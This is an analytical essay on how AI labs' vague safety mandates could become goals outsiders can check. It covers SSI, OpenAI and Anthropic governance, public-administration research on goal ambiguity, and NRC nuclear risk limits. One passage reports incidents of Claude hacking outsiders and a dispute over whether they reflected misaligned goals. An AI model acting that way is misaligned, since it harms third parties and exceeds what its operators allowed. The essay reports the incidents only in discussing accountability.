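# How to Turn a Vague AI Safety Mandate into Goals a Lab Can Be Held To

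## What makes a safety mandate vague

A safety mandate is a broad purpose that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer sets for itself or is given by others, and that includes keeping the technology from doing harm. The leading AI companies, usually called labs, tend to state theirs in one sentence. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at most or all intellectual work. OpenAI has changed the wording of its mission over the years, but the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's corporate charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

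An outsider could not use any of these sentences to judge, ten years later, whether the company had succeeded. Suppose SSI builds a system that cures several diseases, never disobeys its operators, and helps one government dominate its neighbors. Whether that system is safe depends on whether "safe" covers what people do with it or only what it does by itself, which SSI's sentence leaves open. OpenAI's "all of humanity" could mean each person, in which case the mission fails if one translator loses a job and never finds another. If it means humanity in total, OpenAI could declare success even though a great many people ended up worse off. Anthropic's "long-term" puts off judgment until after the careers of anyone who might be held responsible have ended, and "responsibly" describes conduct, so a company that behaved well and failed could claim to have honored it.

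Government agencies have dealt with vague mandates for much longer than AI labs have. American regulators, for example, have worked under instructions to act in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Political scientists and public administration researchers have studied for decades what agencies do with such phrases, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from their work.

### Goals that someone can check

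A mandate is an organization's broad purpose. A goal is an outcome the organization wants, and one mandate usually implies several goals without listing them. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly, the way college admissions stand in for the quality of a high school. A constraint is a condition the organization must respect while pursuing its goals, such as a privacy law or a purchasing rule.

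In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson called a goal operational if someone can compare the state of affairs it describes with the actual one and say unambiguously whether they match. In a review of the book on the forum LessWrong, the policy consultant davekasten gives an example of a non-operational goal: "Promote the long-range security and well-being of the United States".

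The same review retells how the Social Security Administration had to deal with both. The agency originally sent checks to retired people, and anybody could look up whether a check had gone out on time to someone old enough to receive it. Then it took on disability benefits, and its staff had to decide who truly qualified, which was far harder to mark right or wrong. Program deadlines slipped, morale collapsed and the agency fell into a long conflict with Congress. The case is only suggestive, since the new work was also adversarial in a way that mailing pensions never was. But the FBI seems to have drawn the same distinction when it resisted money for narcotics investigations, because its agents could solve a kidnapping but saw no way to solve drug trafficking.

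Private organizations have non-operational goals too. *The Problem of Defining Agency Success* (Wilson, 1993) uses schools, colleges and hospitals as examples and points out that, in a competitive market, they never strictly have to define success, because survival or failure defines it. Their managers want to know sooner how they are doing, so they track crude proxies. A very good inner-city high school may send few students to Princeton but many into decent jobs that no reporting system records. A hospital's recovery rate may depend more on how its patients live than on how its doctors treat them.

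Police departments are worse off because they have no market at all. Murder rates rise and fall for reasons that police only partly control, and the usual substitutes (response times, arrests, the share of cases cleared) record what officers did and may have no bearing on how safe anyone is. Wilson thought the search for a citywide measure was doomed and proposed focusing on a neighborhood with a specific problem, such as a bar with frequent brawls. A hired resident could count panhandlers, suspected drug dealers and people sleeping on the street at fixed hours, or residents could be surveyed by telephone, before the police act and again afterward. "Fewer brawls outside this bar by autumn" is an operational goal, unlike "make this city safe", because it is possible to tell whether a police captain has failed to meet it.

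A lab can borrow this method, but it works less well for AI safety than for policing. Progress in one neighborhood is worth having even if the next one stays dangerous, and Wilson noted that when police push crime out of an area, usually much less than all of it reappears elsewhere. With a superintelligence, a catastrophe in one setting would outweigh good behavior in nine others. The small, checkable goals that a lab can set will therefore be a weaker proxy for its mandate than a quiet street corner is for public order.

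Where goals are hard to check, people judge the organization by its constraints. Wilson observed, in a passage reproduced in *Wilson on Bureaucracy Belated Review* (2013), that police administrators rarely lose their jobs because crime has risen, but can easily lose them if somebody shows that officers beat a prisoner or ignored a call for help. A beating can be tied to a particular victim and date. School administrators, likewise, survive falling reading scores more easily than a row over a controversial textbook. Wilson called such side requirements "contextual goals", and Pandey and Wright, in *Connecting the Dots in Public Management*, note that he used the term broadly, to cover purchasing and personnel procedures, privacy requirements and environmental rules. A lab's critics are likely to be in the same position, because it is much easier to prove that a company skipped a test it had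 promised to run than that its model is unsafe.

### Four kinds of ambiguity

Whether a goal is operational is close to a yes-or-no question. Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies*, wanted to measure degrees of ambiguity instead. They treated goal ambiguity as the leeway a stated goal leaves for interpretation, and split it into four kinds, depending on whether people are trying to understand the goal, act on it, judge progress by it, or rank it against other goals.

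Mission comprehension ambiguity is the leeway in what a mission means, as distinct from how to carry it out. *Organizational Goal Ambiguity and Job Satisfaction in the Public Sector*, a later study of federal agencies, measured it with a 2005 survey of government employees. Staff opinion is an unreliable measure, because ten employees who understand a mission in ten different ways can each report that they understand it perfectly. SSI's sentence is easy to read, but one engineer may take "safe" to mean that the system always obeys its operators, and another that it refuses when the operators want something terrible. No system can do both. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a nonprofit founded by researchers from cryptography and other fields, lists "rigorous definitions of safety objectives" among the things it still has to produce, which implies that the field has no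 agreed definition of "safe".

Directive goal ambiguity is the leeway in turning a mission into instructions for specific actions. Lee (2006), in *The Political Environment of Public Organizations*, explains that Chun and Rainey measured it by dividing the pages of regulations an agency had issued, as printed in the 2000 Code of Federal Regulations, by the pages of statute it administered. An agency with 900 pages of rules under 100 pages of law would score 9. The idea is that vague laws force agencies to write more rules of their own.

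It is an ingenious measure and not a very good one. It correlates at only 0.29 with another measure of directive ambiguity, based on budget details. It also produced an odd result: agencies facing more competing interest groups scored as less ambiguous. One explanation that Lee offers is that officials under a vague statute sometimes choose not to write rules, because an uncertain directive leaves them with more power. If that is right, a low score can mean a precise law or an agency quite content to leave an imprecise one alone. (There is a duller explanation, which is that the interest groups in the data were mostly clients of agencies that hand out benefits, and Congress writes those laws in detail.)

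A lab's mission sentence corresponds to the statute, and the policies the lab writes under it correspond to the regulations. Safe Superintelligence plans to make its systems more capable "as fast as possible" while always keeping safety ahead. That plan doesn't help an engineer decide whether to start a large training run, because safety and capability have no common unit, and without one neither can be ahead of the other. The page count wouldn't detect this problem in a lab that wrote no policies. Such a lab would score zero, the best possible score, however vague its mission.

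Evaluative goal ambiguity is the leeway in judging progress. The measure draws on the performance plans and reports that federal agencies publish under the Government Performance and Results Act. Coders classified every performance indicator in an agency's documents from around 1998 to 2000 as subjective or objective, and as tracking workload or results. The agency's score was the proportion of its indicators that were subjective or workload-oriented. Classifying indicators takes judgment, but the coders mostly agreed. On samples of twenty agencies, a second coder's scores correlated at 0.91 with the originals, and a third coder's, which Lee added, at 0.97. The scores also correlated at 0.52 with grades that Congress's auditors had given 24 agencies for the clarity of their intended performance. This measure is much better supported than the page count.

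Lee argues that because the law demanded objective, results-oriented indicators, an agency that still relied on other kinds must have found its results inherently hard to measure. That was probably true of some agencies, but agencies choose their own indicators, and others may have preferred targets they were sure to hit.

"Safe superintelligence" would score very poorly as a measurable goal. SSI could count the tests it runs, the researchers it employs or the papers it publishes, but these measure only workload. The result it promises is the absence of harm from a superintelligence, which nobody can observe until one exists. By then, the first clear evidence of failure may come too late to help anyone.

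Priority goal ambiguity is the leeway in deciding which of several goals comes first. Chun and Rainey counted an agency's long-term strategic goals and its annual performance targets, converted each count into a standard score (its distance from the average agency, in standard deviations) and took the mean:

priority ambiguity = (z for strategic goals + z for annual targets) / 2

An agency one standard deviation above average in goals and exactly average in targets scores 0.5. The more goals, the harder the ranking.

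SSI has only one goal, so it would get close to the lowest score available. The measure fails most plainly here, because the conflict is inside that goal. When a public agency has a mandate both to develop natural resources and to conserve them, everyone can see that its two goals conflict. "Safe" and "superintelligence" conflict in the same way, but they are phrased as a single goal. SSI does rank them by saying that safety should stay ahead, which is more than many public agencies do. The ranking would be more useful if the company had also said what happens to "as fast as possible" if safety falls behind.

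### Why people write mandates this way

Political compromise explains more of this vagueness than careless drafting does. Legislators who want different things can vote for the same vague sentence, which leaves the agency with their disagreement. Pandey and Wright, summarizing earlier scholarship, list compromise and the ability to respond to many interests among the political benefits of abstract policy. Federal data fit this explanation. Chun and Rainey found more priority ambiguity in agencies with more competing interest groups. Lee found, across 115 agencies, that those drawing more attention from Congress, the president and the media had more priority ambiguity and evaluative ambiguity. These are correlations, and agencies may draw attention because people already dispute their purposes.

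A lab also has to hold a coalition together, and a vague mandate lets people with different aims agree to it. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) describes its team, investors and business model as "all aligned to achieve SSI". A researcher who joins because superintelligence might kill everyone and an investor who expects it to be the most valuable product in history can both sincerely endorse that phrase. A chipmaker can support a plan to expand computing power without having any view about safety. When Nvidia, which sells AI chips, took a substantial stake in SSI, the company said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*.

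A more respectable reason for vagueness is ignorance of the problem. Chun and Rainey found more directive and evaluative ambiguity in agencies that dealt with more complex policy problems. A legislature that does not understand a problem cannot specify in advance what an agency should do about it, and an agency that does not know what causes what cannot say which outcomes to expect from its programs. AI safety is an extreme case. RESI warns that an impossibility result, a proof that no system can have some desired property, may force researchers to reformulate their original problem. A lab that had written a precise definition of "safe" into its founding documents might now be stuck with the wrong one.

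Lack of time is one reason government mandates are vague. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, the US Congress doubled its hours in session from 1,000 to 2,000, and its committee hours rose from 3,000 to 7,500. Pandey and Wright still describe a mismatch between what policymaking institutions can handle and the variety of issues they face. Congress delegates as a result, but lack of time seems unlikely to explain why a lab's founders would leave a single sentence vague.

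The people who write a vague mandate may well want the discretion, though. Politicians leave contentious choices to agencies partly to avoid making them, and officials, as the page counts suggest, sometimes leave a vague directive vague because it gives them room to decide for themselves. Founders who write their own mandate and expect to interpret it later have both motives. To outsiders this looks identical to honest uncertainty, which makes it awkward to criticize. The best clue is probably whether the mandate changes over time, because people who were vague because they did not know tend to get more specific as they learn. A lab whose mandate is no more specific after five years of research has presumably found the vagueness convenient.

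### Where a lab differs from an agency

Agencies must serve goals they did not choose, according to Wikisum's book summary *Wilson Bureaucracy*. A lab chooses its own goals and can usually rewrite them. When an agency drifts from its statute, which someone else wrote, the legislature can complain, but when a lab drifts from its goals, the people best placed to object are often the ones who drafted them.

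Labs also sell products, which ought to make their goals less vague, though sales measure demand and not safety. Chun and Rainey found that agencies drawing more of their money from government budgets, and less from customers, had more directive, evaluative and priority ambiguity, the measures Lee describes. Sales give managers a number to steer by, but customers can want a model very much without knowing whether it is safe. The market's verdict, in Wilson's sense, arrives promptly for the commercial goal but may arrive after an accident for the safety goal.

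SSI has gone further and arranged to have no such verdict for now. The company says its business model leaves "safety, security, and progress" all "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". This may well protect its researchers from a rush to release, but it also removes the one outside signal that every other company gets automatically. In July 2026 Dina still described SSI as a lab with no product. By late August, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), SSI had raised $7 billion and might be about to show one. Until SSI sells a product, only its investors are judging its work, and they can see more than the public can and want a return.

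*Extending goal ambiguity research in government* (Rainey and Jung, 2014) reports that scholars almost unanimously consider public bodies uniquely vague. Yet in surveys, government managers do not describe their goals as any more ambiguous than business managers do, a result that Pandey and Wright acknowledge goes against the conventional wisdom. It is more likely that scholars and managers are answering different questions than that the scholars are wrong. The goals feel clear to a manager who has spent years in an agency and knows what the boss wants, what gets funded and which mistakes end careers, but a citizen reading the statute has none of that knowledge.

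Labs will probably have the same gap, perhaps a wider one, because they are small and secretive and their staff talk to each other all day. An SSI engineer may have a definite idea of what the company is trying to build, which helps with the engineer's work but is no use to anyone outside the company.

### A test for goals

So an outsider must be able to apply the test. Outsiders can hold an organization to a goal if they can tell when the goal was due, whether the organization met it, who is responsible for it, and what happens if the organization missed it.

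The first condition is Wilson's operational goal, with the added requirement that the person making the comparison does not work at the lab. The deadline is a separate condition because a goal with no date can never be missed. Jung (2009), in *Goals, Ambiguity, and Performance in U.S. Federal Programs and Agencies*, added ambiguity about time, targets and program evaluation to the earlier list. The last two conditions concern people more than wording. Missing a precise, dated goal may still change nothing if everybody shared responsibility for it or if there was no penalty for missing it. Whether vagueness also makes an organization perform worse is a separate question. Rainey and Jung, in *A conceptual framework for analysis of goal ambiguity in public organizations*, review claims that it has good effects as well as bad ones.

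A pension check due to a named person on a fixed day has a result that outsiders can check and a deadline. Congress can summon the head of the agency that owes it and cut the agency's budget, which goes a long way toward ensuring that someone answers for a failure and that the failure has consequences. Safe Superintelligence has a goal that no outsider can check, and its only hint of a date is that superintelligence is "within reach". Its statement of purpose names nobody who would answer for a failure and sets no consequence for one.

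## Deciding who says what the mandate means

Somebody will interpret a vague mandate even if nobody has been given that job. When SSI's engineers choose which tests to run on a model and which to leave out, they are already deciding part of what "safe" means. Mission interpretation, in which people in an organization decide what its mandate means in practice, is therefore the first step in turning the mandate into goals. Whoever does it largely determines the measures, targets and deadlines that follow.

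Deciding what the mandate means takes value judgments as well as technical expertise, even when everyone can see the results. In *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, Wilson gives the example of a welfare department that delivers every check within 24 hours of the application. One senator will be pleased and another annoyed, because staff can only work that fast by letting more ineligible people through. No objective standard exists for trading speed against accuracy. A lab makes the same kind of choice when it decides how many harmless questions from biologists its model should refuse in order to block one from a would-be bioterrorist. Experts can estimate how many a given policy would refuse, but someone still has to decide how many are acceptable.

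### How agencies settle it

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, produce electricity and raise living standards in a poor region of the American South. Its leaders promised to work through local institutions instead of imposing plans from Washington. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick described how that promise led the TVA to hand its farm program to the state agricultural colleges and their county agents, who had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that mainly represented better-off farmers.

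Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organization brings outsiders into its policymaking to head off threats to its stability or survival. The TVA's new allies helped defend its electricity business against political attack. But they also got to decide what the farm program was for, which required no amendment to the statute. Prosperous landowners received most of the help, Black agricultural colleges had almost no part in the work, and the TVA abandoned an early policy of keeping wide strips of reservoir shoreline in public hands.

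A lab also has allies it can't do without. The chipmaker Nvidia has a stake in SSI, so a founder who came to read "safe" in a way that called for far fewer chips would have difficult conversations with Nvidia. That doesn't mean Nvidia interprets SSI's mandate.

Robert Katzmann's *Regulatory Bureaucracy* (1980) describes how lawyers and economists at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) disagreed over which cases to bring under the ban on "unfair methods of competition" that the agency enforces. Many of the lawyers wanted trial experience because they hoped to move to private firms, so they favored cases against specific misconduct that could reach a courtroom fairly soon. The economists asked how much consumers stood to gain, so they were skeptical of small, easily won cases and more interested in whole industries where a few firms held most of the market. Those cases could take up years of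 a lawyer's career. The commission sued the eight largest oil companies in 1973 and dropped the suit in 1981 without a trial.

Both professions were responding to the law, but each read the same phrase as describing the job it already knew how to do. People in a lab can do the same with "safe". To a security engineer, it means that nobody steals the model. An alignment researcher, who tries to make a model's aims match what its developers intended, worries about what the model would do if nobody were watching. A company lawyer worries about lawsuits. If nobody deliberately chooses among these readings, the lab will choose by default when it next sets its budget.

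Judges also review how agencies interpret their mandates. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court considered what counted as a "stationary source" of air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency had once treated each piece of equipment in a factory as a source. Under President Reagan, it decided that a whole factory could be one, which let the owner add a dirty boiler after cleaning up another. The Court accepted the new reading and held that where a statute was silent or ambiguous, judges had to defer to any reasonable interpretation by the agency, even if they would have chosen a different one.

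That rule lasted until *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Federal fisheries officials had concluded that a law allowing them to put observers on herring boats also allowed them to make the boats' owners pay for the observers, at up to $710 a day. Six justices overruled *Chevron* in deciding the case, holding that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges may still learn from an agency's experience, and Congress can still give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". The ruling therefore probably matters most where a statute is ambiguous by accident, and less where Congress was openly vague.

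Courts still defer to lab boards roughly as they once deferred to agencies. OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside their stockholders' interests. Under Delaware law, a director meets this duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and someone of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. If Anthropic's directors conclude that the long-term benefit of humanity requires releasing a model this month, a judge who thinks it requires waiting has no ground for overruling them. Members of the public who own no stock can't bring the case.

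### OpenAI's mission

OpenAI's nonprofit has to state its mission every year on its federal tax return, and the tax authorities can use the statement to judge whether it should keep its tax exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the returns for 2016 to 2024. In 2016, OpenAI aimed to advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole", free of any need to make money, and to share its plans openly. It dropped the promise of openness in 2018. In 2021 its aim changed from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying safe AI itself. In 2022 it added the word "safely" to describe AI that "safely benefits humanity". In 2024 it deleted almost everything, leaving only the present one-sentence mission.

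Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that "safely" was missing and connected this with OpenAI's turn toward profit. The timing fits, since chief executive Sam Altman signed OpenAI's 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* in November 2025, about three weeks after the company restructured. But the missing word is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI's public charter had used nearly the same short sentence since 2018, and the phrase "safely benefits humanity" still appears further down the return, in the description of the year's work.

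OpenAI's deletion of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" seems more important. That phrase made clear that financial return was supposed to give way in a conflict, which the word "safely" never did.

By then the wording of the mandate mattered less than who could interpret it. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, oversee charities and could have blocked its restructuring. In October 2025 they allowed it on conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the for-profit company. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order extra safeguards or stop a release, and its chair may not sit on the for-profit board.

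Within a few weeks, OpenAI accepted a binding rule that put safety ahead of stockholders and filed a mission statement that no longer mentioned safety. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) interviews Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, who thinks the deletion changed little because of the binding rule. Fried is less impressed by the people who apply the rule. Nearly every Foundation director also sits on the for-profit board, Altman selected the current members, and OpenAI could ask the attorneys general for looser terms. The attorneys general settled whose interpretation of "safe" prevails without defining the word themselves.

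Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued to enforce its mission, arguing that its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose of the money. A federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026. The verdict left open what the mission requires, because a jury decides a plaintiff's claims and does not write an interpretation for later courts to follow. It also does not bind the two attorneys general, elected officials who were not parties to the suit and who have the ordinary legal power to enforce a charity's purposes. In principle, they can still choose to enforce OpenAI's mission.

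### Anthropic's five pillars

Anthropic's charter was slightly more specific at first. Its 2021 certificate of incorporation committed it to developing AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026), and later versions use "long term benefit" instead. Neither lab's mandate has become more specific over time, which counts against honest uncertainty as the reason for the vagueness.

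Anthropic has done better one level down. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, the company divides its charter into five "pillars". A web page, Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, has a one-line definition of success for each. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. The technical problems of AI safety are solved, so that developers can build and release powerful AI without severe, irreversible harms.
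2. AI developers everywhere follow safe practices, which industry norms sustain and regulators enforce.
3. AI strengthens democracy and global stability, and democracies hold the lead in AI.
4. AI brings unprecedented economic growth, and the prosperity lets every person pursue a good life.
5. AI's benefits reach people everywhere, and so do the opportunities it creates.

An outsider can argue with this interpretation, which also contains things the charter didn't. Nobody could deduce from "the long-term benefit of humanity" that democracies should hold the lead in AI, and a reader in China might reach a different conclusion. Anthropic numbers the pillars, but its summary has no rule for resolving conflicts between them. The first and third could easily conflict, because solving the technical problems might require a slowdown, and the democracies might then lose their lead.

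A safety mandate depends most on the first pillar. Anthropic devotes three pages of assessment to it, but most of the achievements that Daniela Amodei, the company's president, presents in the foreword belong under the other pillars. For example, Claude, Anthropic's AI, designed new protein binders, an early step in making drugs, and helped the World Health Organization's Africa office produce its Ebola situation report in under an hour instead of up to a day. The achievement closest to safety is that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. That work is valuable, but a model that can find flaws for defenders can presumably find them for attackers, so the same number could also be evidence of danger.

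Claude's own conduct is better evidence for or against the first pillar, and here it matters a great deal who does the interpreting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. One concerns a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Under the first reading, the incidents said almost nothing about whether anyone had solved AI safety. Under the second, they would have been some of the most important evidence of the year. (Mowshowitz gives one section of the same post the heading "The Technical Problems of AI Safety Are Not Solved".)

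The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to hold the company to its mission, closes the report with a commentary of about two pages. The commentary comes after Anthropic has chosen the pillars, defined success under each and assessed its own progress. The trustees are therefore responding to the company's reading of the charter, and they exercise their formal power outside the report.

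That power is exercised through the board. Anthropic says it added the Trust because public benefit status lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them answer to anyone for doing so. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which five voting trustees would choose one of the company's five directors at first and eventually three. The trustees also get advance notice of certain major decisions. By October 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public, the Trust could generally elect and remove a majority of the directors.

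However, Gioino reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried considers this the arrangement's main virtue, since trustees who can lose their positions will not push too far. It also means the trustees' reading of the charter holds only as long as investors accept it. According to the October filing, a company owned by Anthropic's founders gets 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. If those votes count in a decision about the Trust, outside investors can't end it without the founders, who may then matter more to the trustees than those investors do.

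Experts interviewed by the Associated Press for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026) thought this structure gives the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come if the public benefit gets expensive. It could now get very expensive, since Anthropic's public offering on November 19 raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

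### Who should interpret it

Founders are the obvious people to interpret the mandate, and at SSI they seem to do so. Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Mira Murati, who also left OpenAI to start a company, installed guardians with power over investors. Founders know what they meant by the mandate, and in a young company nobody else can settle a dispute as quickly. But they also tend to own a lot of stock, which can bias their interpretation. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the financial motive, but people who have spent years on a strategy have other reasons to conclude that the mandate requires it.

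The board has to decide what the mandate means, because the law makes directors responsible, and the board can replace a chief executive who disagrees. OpenAI's board tried this in November 2023, when it fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned, and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats.

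Fried and co-author Idan Reiter compare this with Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, to protect a social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the license of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever overruled them the next year, gave the partner permanent rights, and later spun off its ice cream business. Fried and Reiter argue that the guardians in both companies achieved the opposite of what they intended.

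Two cases can't establish much, and nobody knows what OpenAI would be like if its directors had done nothing. But the directors made an avoidable mistake when they asked several hundred people to accept a judgment about the mission that they had hardly explained. If a board had published its interpretation in advance, the argument would at least be about what the mandate means.

Trustees without stock have the best claim to be neutral about money, and they can think further ahead than the next funding round. But they usually have other jobs, and most of what they know about the company comes from the company itself. Anthropic's trustees have not yet won or lost a public dispute with it.

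Safety staff know far more than people outside the lab. At Anthropic, for example, all full-time employees can read the unredacted version of the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets dated safety goals, so they can compare plans with practice in a way that outsiders can't. The FTC's experience is the main argument against giving safety staff the final say. People who have spent their careers on one part of a problem will tend to think the mandate is about that part, and they have no special authority to decide what everyone else should put up with.

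Of the candidates, only a regulator answers to people who neither work for the lab nor invest in it, but it would also know the least and take the longest to decide. After *Loper Bright*, an American regulator with a vague AI statute would have to persuade a judge that its reading of "safe" was the best one, unless Congress had clearly left the question to the regulator.

A sensible arrangement would probably have safety staff draft the interpretation of the mandate, because nobody else can, and have the board adopt and publish it. A body whose members own no stock in the lab would then have to either approve any later change or publicly object to it. Founders should write down what they meant as early as possible, before they have much to lose by being honest. A regulator should decide the questions that are too important to leave to any of these people, chiefly how much danger a lab may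 impose on a public that never agreed to it.

### Signs of capture

Capture means that one profession or business line has taken over interpreting the mandate. It is rarely announced, but one sign is that people start to treat a means of serving the mandate as the mandate itself. Dario Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which the company raises standards for the whole industry, and maintains that this works far better from the frontier. That may well be true, but a company that believes this can justify almost any commercial decision as a safety measure. Calvin's list includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". A researcher who resigned in September 2026 wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", as Fortune (2026) reported. A lab in this position can ask what evidence would persuade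 it to come second. If nobody there can describe any, the commercial side has probably taken over interpreting the mandate.

Costly decisions are the best evidence on the other side. Amodei's reply to Calvin mentions delaying the Mythos model, filtering biological questions very aggressively, supporting California's AI safety law and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Amodei concedes that a cynic could find an ulterior motive for each. An outsider could still record each time safety and revenue conflicted and which one the lab chose. A lab that reports no such conflicts deserves more suspicion than one that sometimes chose revenue.

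Capture by a profession is easier to spot in the units used to measure success. FTC lawyers would have been happy to count trials. If a lab's "safety" targets all concern model theft, its security engineers have taken over the definition of safety, and if they are all scores on tests of the model's behavior, its evaluators have. This can happen without either group doing anything wrong.

The membership of the interpreting body is worth watching for the same reason. In January 2026 Anthropic announced the departure of two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl, who runs the charity Evidence Action, and Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the economist who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Daniela Amodei said that Bernanke would help the company anticipate how AI affects workforces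 and economies. Adding one economist is reasonable, but a group of five economists would probably interpret "the long-term benefit of humanity" as a question about wages and growth.

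## Setting how much risk is acceptable

Anyone who interprets "safe" has to decide how much danger the word allows. A lab that builds a superintelligence can't reduce the chance of disaster to zero, so it accepts some risk whether or not it states how much. Risk tolerance is the largest probability and severity of harm that an organization says it will accept. American nuclear regulators spent much of the 1980s trying to state theirs, starting from a phrase about as vague as any in a lab's charter.

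### From "adequate protection" to a number

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 called for "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" but left the regulator to define it. Since the 1970s, that regulator has been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, recounts that regulators long avoided asking directly how safe was safe enough. Until 1975, nobody had a method for estimating the risk from a whole reactor. Regulators instead imagined certain severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them, and required several layers of protection.

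In 1979, soon after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, the NRC's expert advisory committee recommended numerical goals. Proposals for the limits differed, and no calculation could have chosen between them. The committee based one trial limit on coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it proposed at most 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity, with a goal of fewer than 2. An industry group wanted to keep a neighbor's risk of death from a plant below 1 in 100,000 a year. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, arguing that people accept about that much risk in everyday life.

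In August 1986 the NRC published its final policy. It stated two goals in words, one of which was that nuclear plants should impose "no significant additional risk to life and health" on individuals. It then gave two numerical objectives for judging whether plants met the goals:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
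- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Americans at the time had roughly a 5-in-10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year and a 2-in-1,000 chance of dying of cancer. The yearly limits follow:

prompt death: 5/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 5 in 10 million

cancer death: 2/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 2 in a million

Among a million people living near plants, about 2,000 die of cancer every year anyway, and plants exactly at the limit would add two. The NRC thought this low enough that neighbors would have no special reason to worry. Many in the industry had wanted a limit of 1%. The NRC added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be "significant", which made the limit less precise.

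A limit tied to other risks loosens when those risks grow. In 2023 about 220,000 Americans died in accidents, or nearly 7 in 10,000, many of them from drug overdoses. Recalculating the rule from that figure would let a reactor be about a third more dangerous because fentanyl had raised the number of accidental deaths. Guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 sensibly still uses 5 in 10 million.

### Limits on the machinery

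Nobody can observe a 5-in-10-million risk of death, so the NRC needed proxies based on the reactor itself. Its 1983 draft policy limited the chance of a core melt to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The commissioners dropped this limit from the final policy, then in 1990 endorsed the same figure for core damage as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark".

The NRC had more trouble setting a limit on releases of radiation. In 1986 it proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it didn't define "large". After several years of trying, its staff concluded that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the goals for risk of death it was supposed to represent, and in 1993 the commissioners let them stop. In 1997 the staff proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 reactor-years for a large *early*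 release, meaning one that happens before people nearby can evacuate. They chose that figure because it would keep the risk of prompt death within its goal. It also equals the core damage benchmark multiplied by a one-in-ten chance that the containment building fails.

A lab that promised less than a one-in-a-million chance of "catastrophe" would have the same problem the NRC had with "large", because it would be setting a precise limit on an event nobody had defined.

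These limits apply to each reactor, and the United States has about 95. If every one of them were exactly at the benchmark:

core damage: 95 × 1/10,000 = 0.0095 a year, or one accident every 105 years

large early release: 95 × 1/100,000 = 0.00095 a year, or one every 1,050 years

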